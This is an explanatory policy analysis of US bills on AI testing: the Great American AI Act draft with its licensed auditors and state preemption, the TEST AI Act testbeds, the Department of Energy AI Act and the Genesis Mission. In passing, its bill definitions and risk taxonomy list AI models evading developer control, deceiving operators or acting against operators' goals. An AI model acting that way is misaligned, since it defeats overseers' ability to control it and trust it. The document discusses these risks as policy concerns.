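The unanimity also depended on what the committee left out. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office complained that Republicans had voted down several Democratic proposals and kept others from consideration by threatening to drop whole bills. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, described one such threat over her amendment to a bill on data centers, and she did not offer the amendment. Neither complaint concerned the testing center, but a committee that avoids contested amendments will produce lopsided votes.

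### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June, three weeks before the markup, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Four more members, two from each party, joined them. The draft would codify the center under its existing name, with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, the same yearly amount Obernolte later proposed at the markup.

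The draft is also more generous about funding and hiring. The center could charge fees to large AI developers and spend the money without waiting for an appropriation. Neither the center nor NIST, under its own special hiring power, would face a cap on technical experts. The draft lists 27 duties for the center, many of which match the Senate bill's. But it omits the usual clause denying the center any regulatory authority, because the center would need some. It also does not require the center to be part of NIST.

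The new duty is to license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Developers would have to hire them if they had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had taken in more than $500 million in revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous year. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Each large developer publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.
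2. The center writes rules for auditors and licenses applicants that are independent of the AI industry and have an adequate plan for checking each kind of catastrophic risk.
3. Within a year of enactment, and twice a year after that, each large developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
4. The auditor reports to the center on whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.
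5. The developer tells the center what it will do in response, and attaches the auditor's signed opinion on whether that is adequate.

The center could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident, and refer violations to the Attorney General. A developer that refused an audit or withheld access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The draft would change the center's position a great deal, because large developers could no longer leave the process if they disliked it. The center itself would still have no right to demand a model and test it. Private auditors would have the compulsory access, while the center would read their reports and supporting materials, decide who could be an auditor and set the minimum requirements for an audit.

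The draft is also clearer about requiring developers to undergo audits than about requiring them to fix what auditors find. It sets penalties for failing to hire an auditor, provide access, file reports or keep records, and it would require developers to comply with their own frameworks. But it has no express penalty for a developer that disagrees when an auditor finds its framework too weak, and nothing in it lets the center block a release.

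A company would also choose its own auditor, and presumably pay it, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness might lose customers. The draft would require the center to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out not to limit catastrophic risk adequately. But it would also protect auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where a victim could prove willful misconduct. Nearly all the pressure on auditors to be careful would therefore have to come from the center, which could not apply much if it had too few staff.

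The draft does not fully reconcile the two roles. It keeps the rule that no government may regulate a company using information the company gave the center, but it also directs the center to refer matters for enforcement when they arise from audits. The rule may cover only volunteered information, but the text would let a company's lawyers argue otherwise.

### The price in state laws

Along with the audits, the bill included a preemption provision that would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use a model after its release, and their general laws would remain in force.

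Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an explanatory document from Trahan's office. According to that document, the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

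Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it did enough to justify overriding the states. Both groups had supported bills to codify the center, so they objected to accepting preemption in exchange for testing rather than to the testing itself. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

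Supporters had a reasonable argument. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped release the draft, said a patchwork of fifty state laws would slow American companies and do little for consumers. Building a frontier model is not really a local activity, and state attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal rules.

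The timing supports the critics' case, though. The limit on state laws appears to take effect at once, while developers would have a year to arrange their first audit. Unless Congress renewed them, the audits would then end after about two years. The limit would end at the same time, but the two have separate expiry clauses, so a later Congress could renew the limit and let the audits lapse.

H.R. 9363 avoided this dispute by keeping only the center from the draft and dropping the audits and the preemption. Members could then vote for a testing center without also voting to override state law or regulate anyone. The audit provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

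### How the House and Senate versions compare

| | AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Great American AI Act draft (House) | Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with developers | Center must set up a process for them | Not among the center's duties | Not among the center's duties, but a separate voluntary test programme |
| Foreign models | Must evaluate them | Must evaluate them | Not mentioned |
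| Standards for developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, plus binding rules on audits | Voluntary |
| Private auditors | No role | Center licenses them | No role |
| Work outside testing | Mainly tracking AI progress in the US and abroad | Labeling AI content, job training, chip supply, fraud | Labeling AI content, job training, chip supply, fraud |
| Money authorized | $20 million a year for six years | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | None for the center |
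| Specially hired experts | 15 for the center | No limit | 30 across NIST |
| Expiry of the center | After five years | After three years | None |

For the testing that CAISI actually does, the first House bill offers the best protection while it lasts.

### No vote on the House floor

H.R. 9363 cleared committee a week after Obernolte introduced it and then stalled, much as the 2024 bill had. It was one of 11 AI bills to clear committee that summer. As of 17 September, none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

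The bills had little time to advance because Congress met only briefly in September before members left to campaign until mid-November. Action was unlikely, as Shutt (2026) reported in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

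In mid-November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the June committee vote as the bill's last action. As of early December 2026, no House bill to codify the center appears to have had a floor vote, and Obernolte's $100 million proposal remains withdrawn.

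## The TEST AI Act and a joint NIST and Energy Department testbed

The Energy Department has nuclear weapons scientists and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and codifying CAISI would not give it either. The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted AI Act, or TEST AI Act, would have the department and NIST build AI testbeds together. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced it in October 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a rewritten version in July 2024, and Luján introduced another in May 2025.

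The bill became narrower with each version. The 2023 text would have supported federal oversight of commercial AI, while the 2025 text would create a pilot programme to find out how to measure the AI that federal agencies use.

### Why the bill joins two departments

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), an agreement with the Commerce Department, describes what the Energy Department could add to NIST's measurement expertise. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, which at the time ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. It also includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

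Neither NIST nor the Energy Department could do a good job alone of testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The department's weapons scientists could check the model's answers. NIST specializes in designing tests whose scores other laboratories can reproduce and testers can compare across models.

The bill also has local appeal. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Looks to Improve AI Testing* lists five sponsors of the 2025 version, four of whom represent states with national laboratories: Luján, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Dick Durbin of Illinois and Jim Risch of Idaho. The fifth is Peter Welch of Vermont. In *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025), Risch called the Idaho National Laboratory a leader in AI and cybersecurity.

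### How the 2025 version would work

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) puts NIST in charge of the pilot, in coordination with the Energy Department. It would work as follows:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce and Energy Secretaries sign a memorandum that gives NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff, facilities and research programmes. They later review it every two years.
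2. Within 90 days of the signing, the Commerce Secretary sets up a working group of up to ten people. Three seats go to the two secretaries and NIST's director, or their designees, and those three choose the rest from companies and universities.
3. Within another year, the group writes a strategy for measuring AI systems, which the Commerce Department publishes.
4. Within two years of enactment, NIST develops testbeds that follow the strategy and uses them to try out measurement standards. People from government, industry and universities review the results.
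5. Within 180 days of completing the first demonstration, NIST reports to Congress on its findings, the money and staff it needs, and any changes in the law it recommends.

The strategy would have to identify the standards the group considers necessary, including those for reliability, performance, capability, security, privacy and bias in data. It would also cover interpretability, which is how far people can understand why a system produced a given answer, and the limits of what each system is suited for. Including bias is a little surprising, since the Future of AI Innovation Act lost its own provisions on bias in 2024.

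The schedule is too tight at the end. If the departments used all the time allowed for the first three steps, they would finish the strategy about 635 days after enactment. NIST would then have about three months to develop testbeds based on it.

The bill excludes only citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the working group, so a company that sells AI to the government could help decide how the government measures that company's products. Excluding every supplier would keep out many of the people who understand the systems best, but the bill could at least have required members to disclose their interests.

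### The version the committee approved

The 2025 text omits red teams, classified testbeds and an expiry date, all of which were in the version the committee approved in 2024. That version had no working group. The December 2024 printing of the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2024) contains both that version and the original.

Under the 2024 version, NIST and the Energy Department would start a joint pilot within a year of enactment to find out whether testbeds for red-teaming and blue-teaming were feasible and worthwhile. They would have to set up at least one testbed. The testbeds would help develop standards for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, data and networks that put critical infrastructure or national security at substantial risk. The departments' memorandum would have to provide for a classified testbed, if necessary, for risks such as the spread of weapons of mass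 destruction.

The departments would agree on measures of success within a year of starting. They would evaluate the pilot and send Congress their findings within three years of starting, and every year after that. The pilot and the memorandum would end seven years after enactment.

The 2024 version defines national security as protecting the United States "from foreign aggression" and excludes the country's "general welfare". The drafters probably wanted to stop officials from treating misinformation or discrimination as a security matter. Read strictly, though, the definition also excludes an American terrorist's use of a model to make a pathogen.

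A more serious problem is that the last few lines of the 2024 version would have deleted the subsection of NIST's governing statute that lets it set up AI testbeds. Once the pilot ended after seven years, NIST would have had less explicit authority to build them than it had before the bill. The 2023 version would have rewritten the subsection, and the 2025 version would not change it.

The approved text also contains long rules on foreign visitors to any national laboratory, whether or not it has an AI testbed. The Energy Department's counterintelligence office would advise laboratories about risky visitors from certain rival countries, and the department would tell Congress every quarter how often a laboratory had gone against that advice. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), the rewrite that Luján filed with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had only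 one sentence on research security.

### Whose systems the testbeds would test

Senator Luján's office (2023) promised that the original bill would improve the reliability of "commercial and federal AI systems". The 2023 text also called for yearly assessments of how people might misuse AI. The 2024 version gave the pilot a "primary focus" on systems that agencies use or are considering, but did not exclude others. The 2025 version covers only AI that agencies use or will use.

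A testbed for the AI that agencies use has a different purpose from one for frontier models. An agency that handles benefit claims wants to know how often a product misreads a claim and whether it leaks personal data. As a customer, the agency can refuse to buy a product that the seller won't let it test. CAISI mostly wants to know what a very capable model could help an attacker do, and it prefers to find out before the model's release, when no agency is using it yet.

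The two overlap because agencies use commercial frontier models and the 2025 bill includes "capability" in its list of things to measure. A testbed under that bill could examine a model that an agency planned to adopt. It could not easily examine an unreleased model that no agency had asked for or a Chinese model that no agency would buy, which are among the models the government has most reason to worry about.

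None of the versions would require a company to hand over a model.

### The agreement the departments already have

The departments completed the bill's first step, a memorandum between them, without the bill being enacted. The Energy Department's under secretary for science signed the memorandum on 22 July 2024, nine days before the committee voted on the bill, and NIST's director signed it a month later.

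The memorandum divides the work by subject and secrecy:

- The Energy Department leads all tests for nuclear and radiological threats. It also runs chemical and biological tests, both classified and unclassified.
- The Commerce Department leads unclassified tests for other risks, including cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control, and shares the chemical and biological work.
- The Commerce Department negotiates with AI companies for access to models on behalf of both.

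Neither department got the job of running classified cyber tests, perhaps because other agencies have more expertise. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce on AI and national security that included the two departments, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and others (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024). It did not need a new law to do so either.

The memorandum creates no binding obligations and commits no money. It refers to Biden's revoked executive order, but its legal authority comes from older statutes. By its own terms, it lasts until August 2029, though either department can leave earlier with 30 days' notice.

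### Problems of joint control

The most awkward problem is who gets to see the results. For a nuclear test, the Commerce Department would negotiate access to the model, an Energy Department laboratory would run the test, and the result might be classified. Under the memorandum, Commerce staff learn classified conclusions only if they have a clearance and a need to know. NIST could tell a developer that its model has a problem without being able to explain what it is.

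No version of the TEST AI Act specifies who owns the results or who may publish them. The 2025 version requires outsiders to review the results but has no rule to protect companies' trade secrets. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 has a confidentiality rule, but it is too broad and would shut out even the Energy Department.

The two departments are also likely to clash over priorities, because the national laboratories have their own research to run on their supercomputers. The memorandum commits the Energy Department only to its "best effort within existing processes" to accommodate requests for computing time. The 2024 bill would have required enough access for NIST's needs, but it made the two departments joint decision-makers without saying what happens if they disagree. The 2025 bill puts NIST in charge but lets the Energy Secretary determine what access is necessary. NIST would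 therefore be responsible for meeting the deadlines while the Energy Department controlled much of what it needed to meet them.

Under the memorandum, each department pays its own costs, and no version of the TEST AI Act changes this. The Energy Department would therefore have to pay for work that NIST had planned, which gives it good reason to do as little of that work as possible. The Future of AI Innovation Act's reimbursement rule would remove this problem, but NIST would then have to find the money.

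The Future of AI Innovation Act lets "the Secretary" waive reimbursement when that would help the Commerce Department's missions, but the section does not specify which secretary. If it means the Energy Secretary, the department that would lose the money decides. If it means the Commerce Secretary, NIST's parent department could waive what NIST owes, although the next clause forbids the Commerce Secretary to use the Energy Department's money.

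### The votes and the cost estimate

The Senate Commerce Committee says it approved the TEST AI Act on 31 July 2024 in a single voice vote on 24 bills. Others in the group dealt with sea turtles, hotel fees and illegally caught red snapper. Committees usually reserve such group votes for bills that members don't want to spend time contesting.

The bill's one prominent opponent was Ted Cruz. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) reported that he would oppose the AI bills approved that day, including the TEST AI Act, unless the sponsors amended them before they reached the floor. He considered them regulatory overreach, which is a strange description of a pilot programme aimed mainly at the government's own software. The committee formally reported the bill on 17 December, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*, and it lapsed about two weeks later without a floor vote.

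The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) projected that the bill would have no effect from 2025 to 2034 on revenue or on direct spending, which does not require a yearly appropriation. The testbeds could still cost money if Congress appropriated it, but the office did not estimate how much. It estimated that a heat illness bill in the same document would cost $22 million over five years, but that bill authorized $5 million a year, while no version of the TEST AI Act authorizes a specific sum. The office also found that the TEST AI Act would impose no mandates on companies or on state and local governments.

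The 2025 version, S. 1633, has made even less progress. AIP's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act* lists its introduction on 7 May 2025 as the only action, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB1633* found no companion bill in the House. The bill would first have to get through Cruz's committee. As majority leader since January 2025, Thune has much control over floor votes, but he is not among the new version's sponsors.

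A separate House proposal also includes a joint testbed. The contents page of *The Great American AI Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, lists sections on testbeds, reimbursement and a progress report, with nearly the same headings as those in the Future of AI Innovation Act.

### What the bills would add to existing powers

| | TEST AI Act, 2024 version | TEST AI Act, 2025 version | Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 |
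|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | NIST and Energy Department jointly | NIST, with Energy Department | NIST and Energy Department jointly, with the National Science Foundation |
| Systems tested | Mainly those that agencies use or are considering | Those that agencies use or will use | Any, including foundation models that developers volunteer |
| Main purpose | Finding and fixing security weaknesses | Developing measurement standards | Testing for security risks, developing standards and encouraging outside testers |
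| Classified testbed | If necessary | Not mentioned | If necessary |
| Payment for Energy Department's help | Not specified | Not specified | NIST pays, unless waived |
| Expiry | After seven years | None | After seven years |

Of the three bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act is by far the one most clearly about frontier models. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Maria Cantwell said the 2024 version's joint testbeds would "assess the most complex AI models". The 2026 text would require the departments to look for cheaper ways to run tests and, where practicable, to develop tests that need high, medium and low amounts of computing power. They would also have to consider how the tests apply to models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen.

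Its methods for judging success are weaker. The departments would measure whether the programme encouraged collaboration and the use of AI, but not whether the tests found dangerous flaws. The deadlines for establishing the programme and for submitting the first progress report are both one year after enactment, so the report might have almost nothing to cover.

Neither bill would add much legal power, because the departments can already build testbeds and work together. NIST launched its own testbed programme in July 2026, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026). In October, the company Scale released a benchmark for risks from AI in chemistry through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

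The clearest new power is the Future of AI Innovation Act's exemption from public records requests. The departments could not create such an exemption by agreement, although the law already protects many trade secrets. The bill would also let them meet its testbed requirement with an existing programme, so they might comply partly by relabeling what they already do.

The 2025 TEST AI Act would mostly add deadlines, reports to Congress and a requirement to publish the measurement strategy. The publication requirement matters because the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release the document or the measures it uses, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The TEST AI Act would not force the release of that framework, but it would let companies and researchers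 see how the government planned to measure the AI it uses itself.

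## The Department of Energy AI Act and the national-laboratory programme

While the TEST AI Act would have had the Energy Department's laboratories help NIST with testing, the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) would have given the department its own AI programme. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia independent who chaired the Senate energy committee, introduced it with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, on 10 July 2024. As introduced, it authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. The House bill to codify the AI Safety Institute, introduced two months later, authorized $10 million for one year.

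The programme included a section on evaluating AI risks, but it was mainly a plan to use AI for science, energy and national security. Congress didn't enact the bill. The Trump administration later started a similar science programme, the Genesis Mission, which seems to have no equivalent of the section on risk.

### The FASST proposal

The department announced the programme, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), on 7 May 2024. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, asked people to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). That September, Helena Fu, who ran the department's office for emerging technologies, told senators that FASST's models would learn from scientific data whose origins the department could trust, whereas commercial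 language models learn from text that people have put on the internet. Her remarks are in the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025).

The bill would have written FASST into law in four parts: data, computing, models and applications. U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) contains the original text and the version the energy committee approved in November 2024.

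The data would have come largely from the department's 34 user facilities, which include particle accelerators and powerful light sources. The facilities produce enormous quantities of measurements, but someone has to organize and sometimes label them before a model can learn from them. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the hearing that this preparation was "not the most exciting piece of the work" but the most important.

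The department would have bought or developed energy-efficient AI supercomputers, some for classified work. It would also have built "early-stage AI testbeds", where engineers would have tried out new software, hardware and algorithms. These testbeds had little to do with checking whether a company's model was dangerous. The bill's definition of a testbed covers almost any facility for testing "scientific theories and new technologies".

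The bill would have required the department to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and for national security within three years. The same part called for research on AI safety and on alignment, which it defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions.

The department would then have adapted the models to particular problems. Examples in *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2024) included controlling the electric grid, finding critical minerals underground and modernizing the nuclear deterrent.

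S. 4664 defines a foundation model as one that, among other things, is good at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security or public health, or could easily become good at them. This wording seems to come from Biden's executive order, which used it to identify models the government should worry about. Read literally, the bill would have directed the department to build dangerous models and offer some of them for open science.

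National laboratories would have competed to host at least eight AI research centers, each receiving at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. The department would also have had to hire and train at least 500 new researchers.

### The risk programme

The bill would have required the Energy Secretary to run "a comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI systems. The secretary would have consulted the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency.

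The programme's only specific task was to write a taxonomy of the risks relevant to the department's work. The original bill listed seven abilities of AI that the taxonomy had to cover:

- generating information at a given level of classification;
- helping to generate information about nuclear weapons;
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy supplies;
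- helping to create malware and other serious cyber threats;
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security;
- deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or acting against an operator's goals;
- acting with little human intervention in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The item on classification covers the risk that a model could combine public facts into something the government would treat as secret. Testers without access to the secrets would have trouble noticing this, so the department is unusually well placed to check for it.

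The last two items concern models that misbehave on their own, which one might not expect from a department focused mainly on weapons and energy. Three weeks after Manchin introduced his bill, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act that no longer included testing for unexpected behavior.

The department maintains the nuclear arsenal, so public trust is an awkward subject for it to assess. A model that made a good argument against nuclear weapons might well reduce trust in national security policy.

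The energy committee added two more items: the vulnerability of AI systems to data theft or tampering, and any unforeseen risk the secretary chose to include.

A taxonomy can guide testers, but the bill did not require anyone to test a particular model. It set no deadline for the risk programme and, apart from an annual report to Congress on FASST as a whole, did not specify who would receive the results. Manchin told the hearing that his bill would "verify the safety of new large language models". The closest provision in the text was a general duty to evaluate risks, which a secretary could have met in less demanding ways.

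The bill also left the choice of laboratories to the department. The National Nuclear Security Administration would probably have led the nuclear work, since Fu said it was already pairing data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts to assess models. Gleason named four laboratories with groups working to protect AI systems from cyberattack: Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore.

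On access to companies' models, the bill would have required the department only to "seek to establish partnerships" with private companies and nonprofits and to protect any information they shared. Fu said that the nuclear agency had been evaluating both open and proprietary models since before Biden's order, so at least some access was possible without a law. But the bill would have given the department no new way to examine a company's model if the company refused.

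### How much of the programme was testing

The original bill would have reserved money for two purposes: at least 10 percent, or $240 million a year, for education and training, and another $240 million for eight centers at $30 million each. It set no minimum for evaluating risks, so the department could have spent little on the taxonomy and nearly all the remaining money on science.

Some of the other work the bill called for would have helped testers, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, and shared data platforms for research on risk. But a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts the properties of a new alloy would not show whether the model can write malware.

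Other sections of the bill had even less to do with testing. They covered the use of AI to speed up environmental permits, a rule on connecting power plants to the grid and a report on the electricity needs of data centers. The bill would also have established an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology in law, in effect codifying the office of almost the same name that Fu already directed.

Evaluation is a similarly minor part of Fu's written testimony. She listed the department's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse among its activities under Biden's order. Near the end, she argued that FASST would support the AI Safety Institute and give the government "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model capabilities".

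A government that trains large models itself should be better at judging what companies tell it about theirs, which is probably the best argument for treating FASST as a testing programme. Oak Ridge had already worked with Microsoft and the chip company AMD on software to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. But the benefit is indirect, and officials could get some of it much more cheaply by hiring people who had built models elsewhere.

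### The case for the bill

Manchin's main argument was that the government had already paid for most of what it needed. The national laboratories had 40,000 staff, the world's two fastest supercomputers and more classified scientific data than anyone else. At an earlier hearing, transcribed in Rev's *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he cited the $1.8 billion the department's exascale project spent on the newest generation of supercomputers, and said building on such programmes would avoid waste. He also argued that companies would neglect fields without an established market, such as nuclear security.

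AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron signed a letter supporting the bill. All five make or design computer hardware, so they had a commercial interest in a programme that would buy a lot of it. SIIA (2024), the software trade group that later endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, called FASST "among the most significant efforts" by the government to realize AI's potential.

Competition with China came up repeatedly at the hearing. Manchin displayed a chart of each country's share of high-quality research papers. China had 37 percent of the AI papers and the United States had 13 percent. He described these figures as showing China's "capabilities", but they measured publications. Another witness, Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, said that American companies undisputedly had the most capable frontier models, although he thought the Chinese company DeepSeek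 was becoming competitive. Kaushik had better evidence of the laboratories' value, which was that a Chinese five-year plan named Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as models to copy.

None of this is a strong argument for the risk programme in particular. China's progress is a reason to build better AI, and perhaps to test Chinese models, but it doesn't show that the Energy Department should test American ones. The department's classified knowledge is a stronger reason for it to test them, at least for risks involving nuclear weapons.

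### Duplication, security and accountability

Manchin himself worried about duplication and asked whether Congress had paid the National Science Foundation to recreate what the laboratories already did. Fu and Gleason replied that the foundation supports universities and trains people, while the laboratories handle problems that need very large teams and machines. Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, raised the same concern about quantum computing. Fu assured him there was no duplication, but he asked her to watch for it.

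FASST could also have overlapped with the AI Safety Institute. John Hickenlooper, a sponsor of the Senate bill to codify the institute, asked Fu how the two would work together. She mentioned the memorandum between the departments and said she hoped the nuclear agency's experience would help the institute. S. 4664 contains little about how they would work together. It makes the Commerce Secretary one of several officials to consult on risk, but does not mention NIST or the institute.

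John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, was more concerned about spying. He cited a report in which the company Strider Technologies found that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. His concern applies to AI testing because a laboratory that held unreleased models, perhaps without their safeguards, would be an attractive target for spies.

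Barrasso also complained that the department had classified an unclassified 2023 report by the contractor MITRE on counterintelligence at the laboratories, and then refused to release it. If he is right, this is a good reason to worry about making the department responsible for testing. Some results about weapons have to stay secret, but a department with broad powers to classify can also hide results that merely embarrass it. The bill provided for no outside review. Paul DeCotis, a consultant quoted by Utility Dive, thought the government's use of AI needed "a sound and responsible governance and compliance structure", but the bill did not set one up.

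The department would also have had trouble finding the staff. Fu told the committee that companies pay considerably more than the laboratories, and Gleason said Oak Ridge loses a lot of people to industry. The bill ordered the department to hire 500 researchers without giving it any special power to raise their pay.

### How the bill lost its money

The energy committee approved the bill on 19 November 2024. The Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2024) lists it among 75 bills that the committee approved that day. Others dealt with ski area fees, battlefields and the name of a visitor center in Maine.

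The approved version kept all four parts of FASST, the eight centers, the 500 researchers and the risk programme, but it removed the $2.4 billion a year, the $30 million minimum for each center and the share for education. It still authorized spending only to screen foreign visitors to the laboratories, under rules that closely resemble those in the 2024 version of the TEST AI Act.

FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) notes that the committee reported the bill without a written report, so there is no official explanation. The committee probably thought a bill without a $12 billion cost would have a better chance of passing in the last weeks of the Congress.

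Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a smaller House version, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (H.R. 9671), on 18 September 2024. It authorized $300 million a year for six years, an eighth of the original Senate figure. The bill would have required the Energy Secretary to review the department's own policies on AI risk and write a taxonomy, but it listed no hazards for the taxonomy to cover. The only testbed it required was for making data centers more energy-efficient. The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote, according to the committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720*.

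Neither bill became law before the Congress ended in January 2025, when Manchin left the Senate.

### The Genesis Mission

Six months later, Congress funded much of the same science through the July 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The law appropriated $150 million for the department to prepare scientific data and begin developing "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. The money was available until 30 September 2026, according to *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law also gave the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million to speed up its missions with AI, according to AIP.

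The $150 million was about fifteen times what CAISI received for 2026. It was also an appropriation, which S. 4664 would not have provided even in its original form.

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed the order launching the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, the text of the order, describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, leads the mission overall, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries it out. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics.

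Wright's main task is to build an American Science and Security Platform, which would link the laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data. The administration hopes to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, and officials have compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme (McKenzie, 2025). Manchin had made the Manhattan Project comparison at his 2024 hearing.

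Genesis closely resembles the science parts of FASST. In *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, the U.S. Department of Energy announced more than $320 million in awards for Genesis, funded by the 2025 budget law and other appropriations. The awards support an American Science Cloud and a group of projects to build AI models for science.

| Part of FASST | In the 2024 bill | What followed |
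|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect scientific data and prepare it for training | Money in the 2025 budget law |
| Computing | New AI supercomputers, and testbeds for hardware and software | A platform linking the laboratories' supercomputers |
| Models | Foundation models for science and national security | Money for science models and for AI at the nuclear agency |
| Applications | Problems in science, energy and national security | Six priority fields |
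| Risk evaluation | A programme to evaluate risks, with a taxonomy | No apparent equivalent in Genesis |

The Genesis Mission has the same legal weakness as CAISI, since a later president could revoke the executive order behind it. To deal with this, Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act (H.R. 6360) on 2 December 2025. The bill would give the whole order "the force and effect of law" (U.S. Congress, 2025). This would be quick, but Congress would be adopting a text that the White House wrote for its own use. The order sets up no risk programme, and the bill would not add one.

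The GENESIS Act has attracted much less support than the bills to codify CAISI. AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists two Republican cosponsors and no Democrats. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *GENESIS Act* (2025). Members who like the programme may see little need for a statute while the president supports it and funding is arriving. At a December 2025 hearing on the department's reorganization, Brian Babin, the House Science Committee's chairman, promised to work with the department on their shared priorities. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* (2025), he also warned against ceding scientific leadership to the Chinese Communist Party, an argument Manchin also made.

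### What became of the testing

The Energy Department kept evaluating models after S. 4664 lapsed, because the work had never depended on the bill. Its memorandum with the Commerce Department still gives it the lead on nuclear-related tests of AI models, including classified tests of companies' models. But the testing has no statute of its own and is not among Genesis's priorities, so the laboratories could easily assign their computers and experts to other work.

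The idea of putting the programme into law has survived in a very different bill, which would make evaluation by the Energy Department compulsory. Its sponsors are Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who sat on Manchin's committee, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

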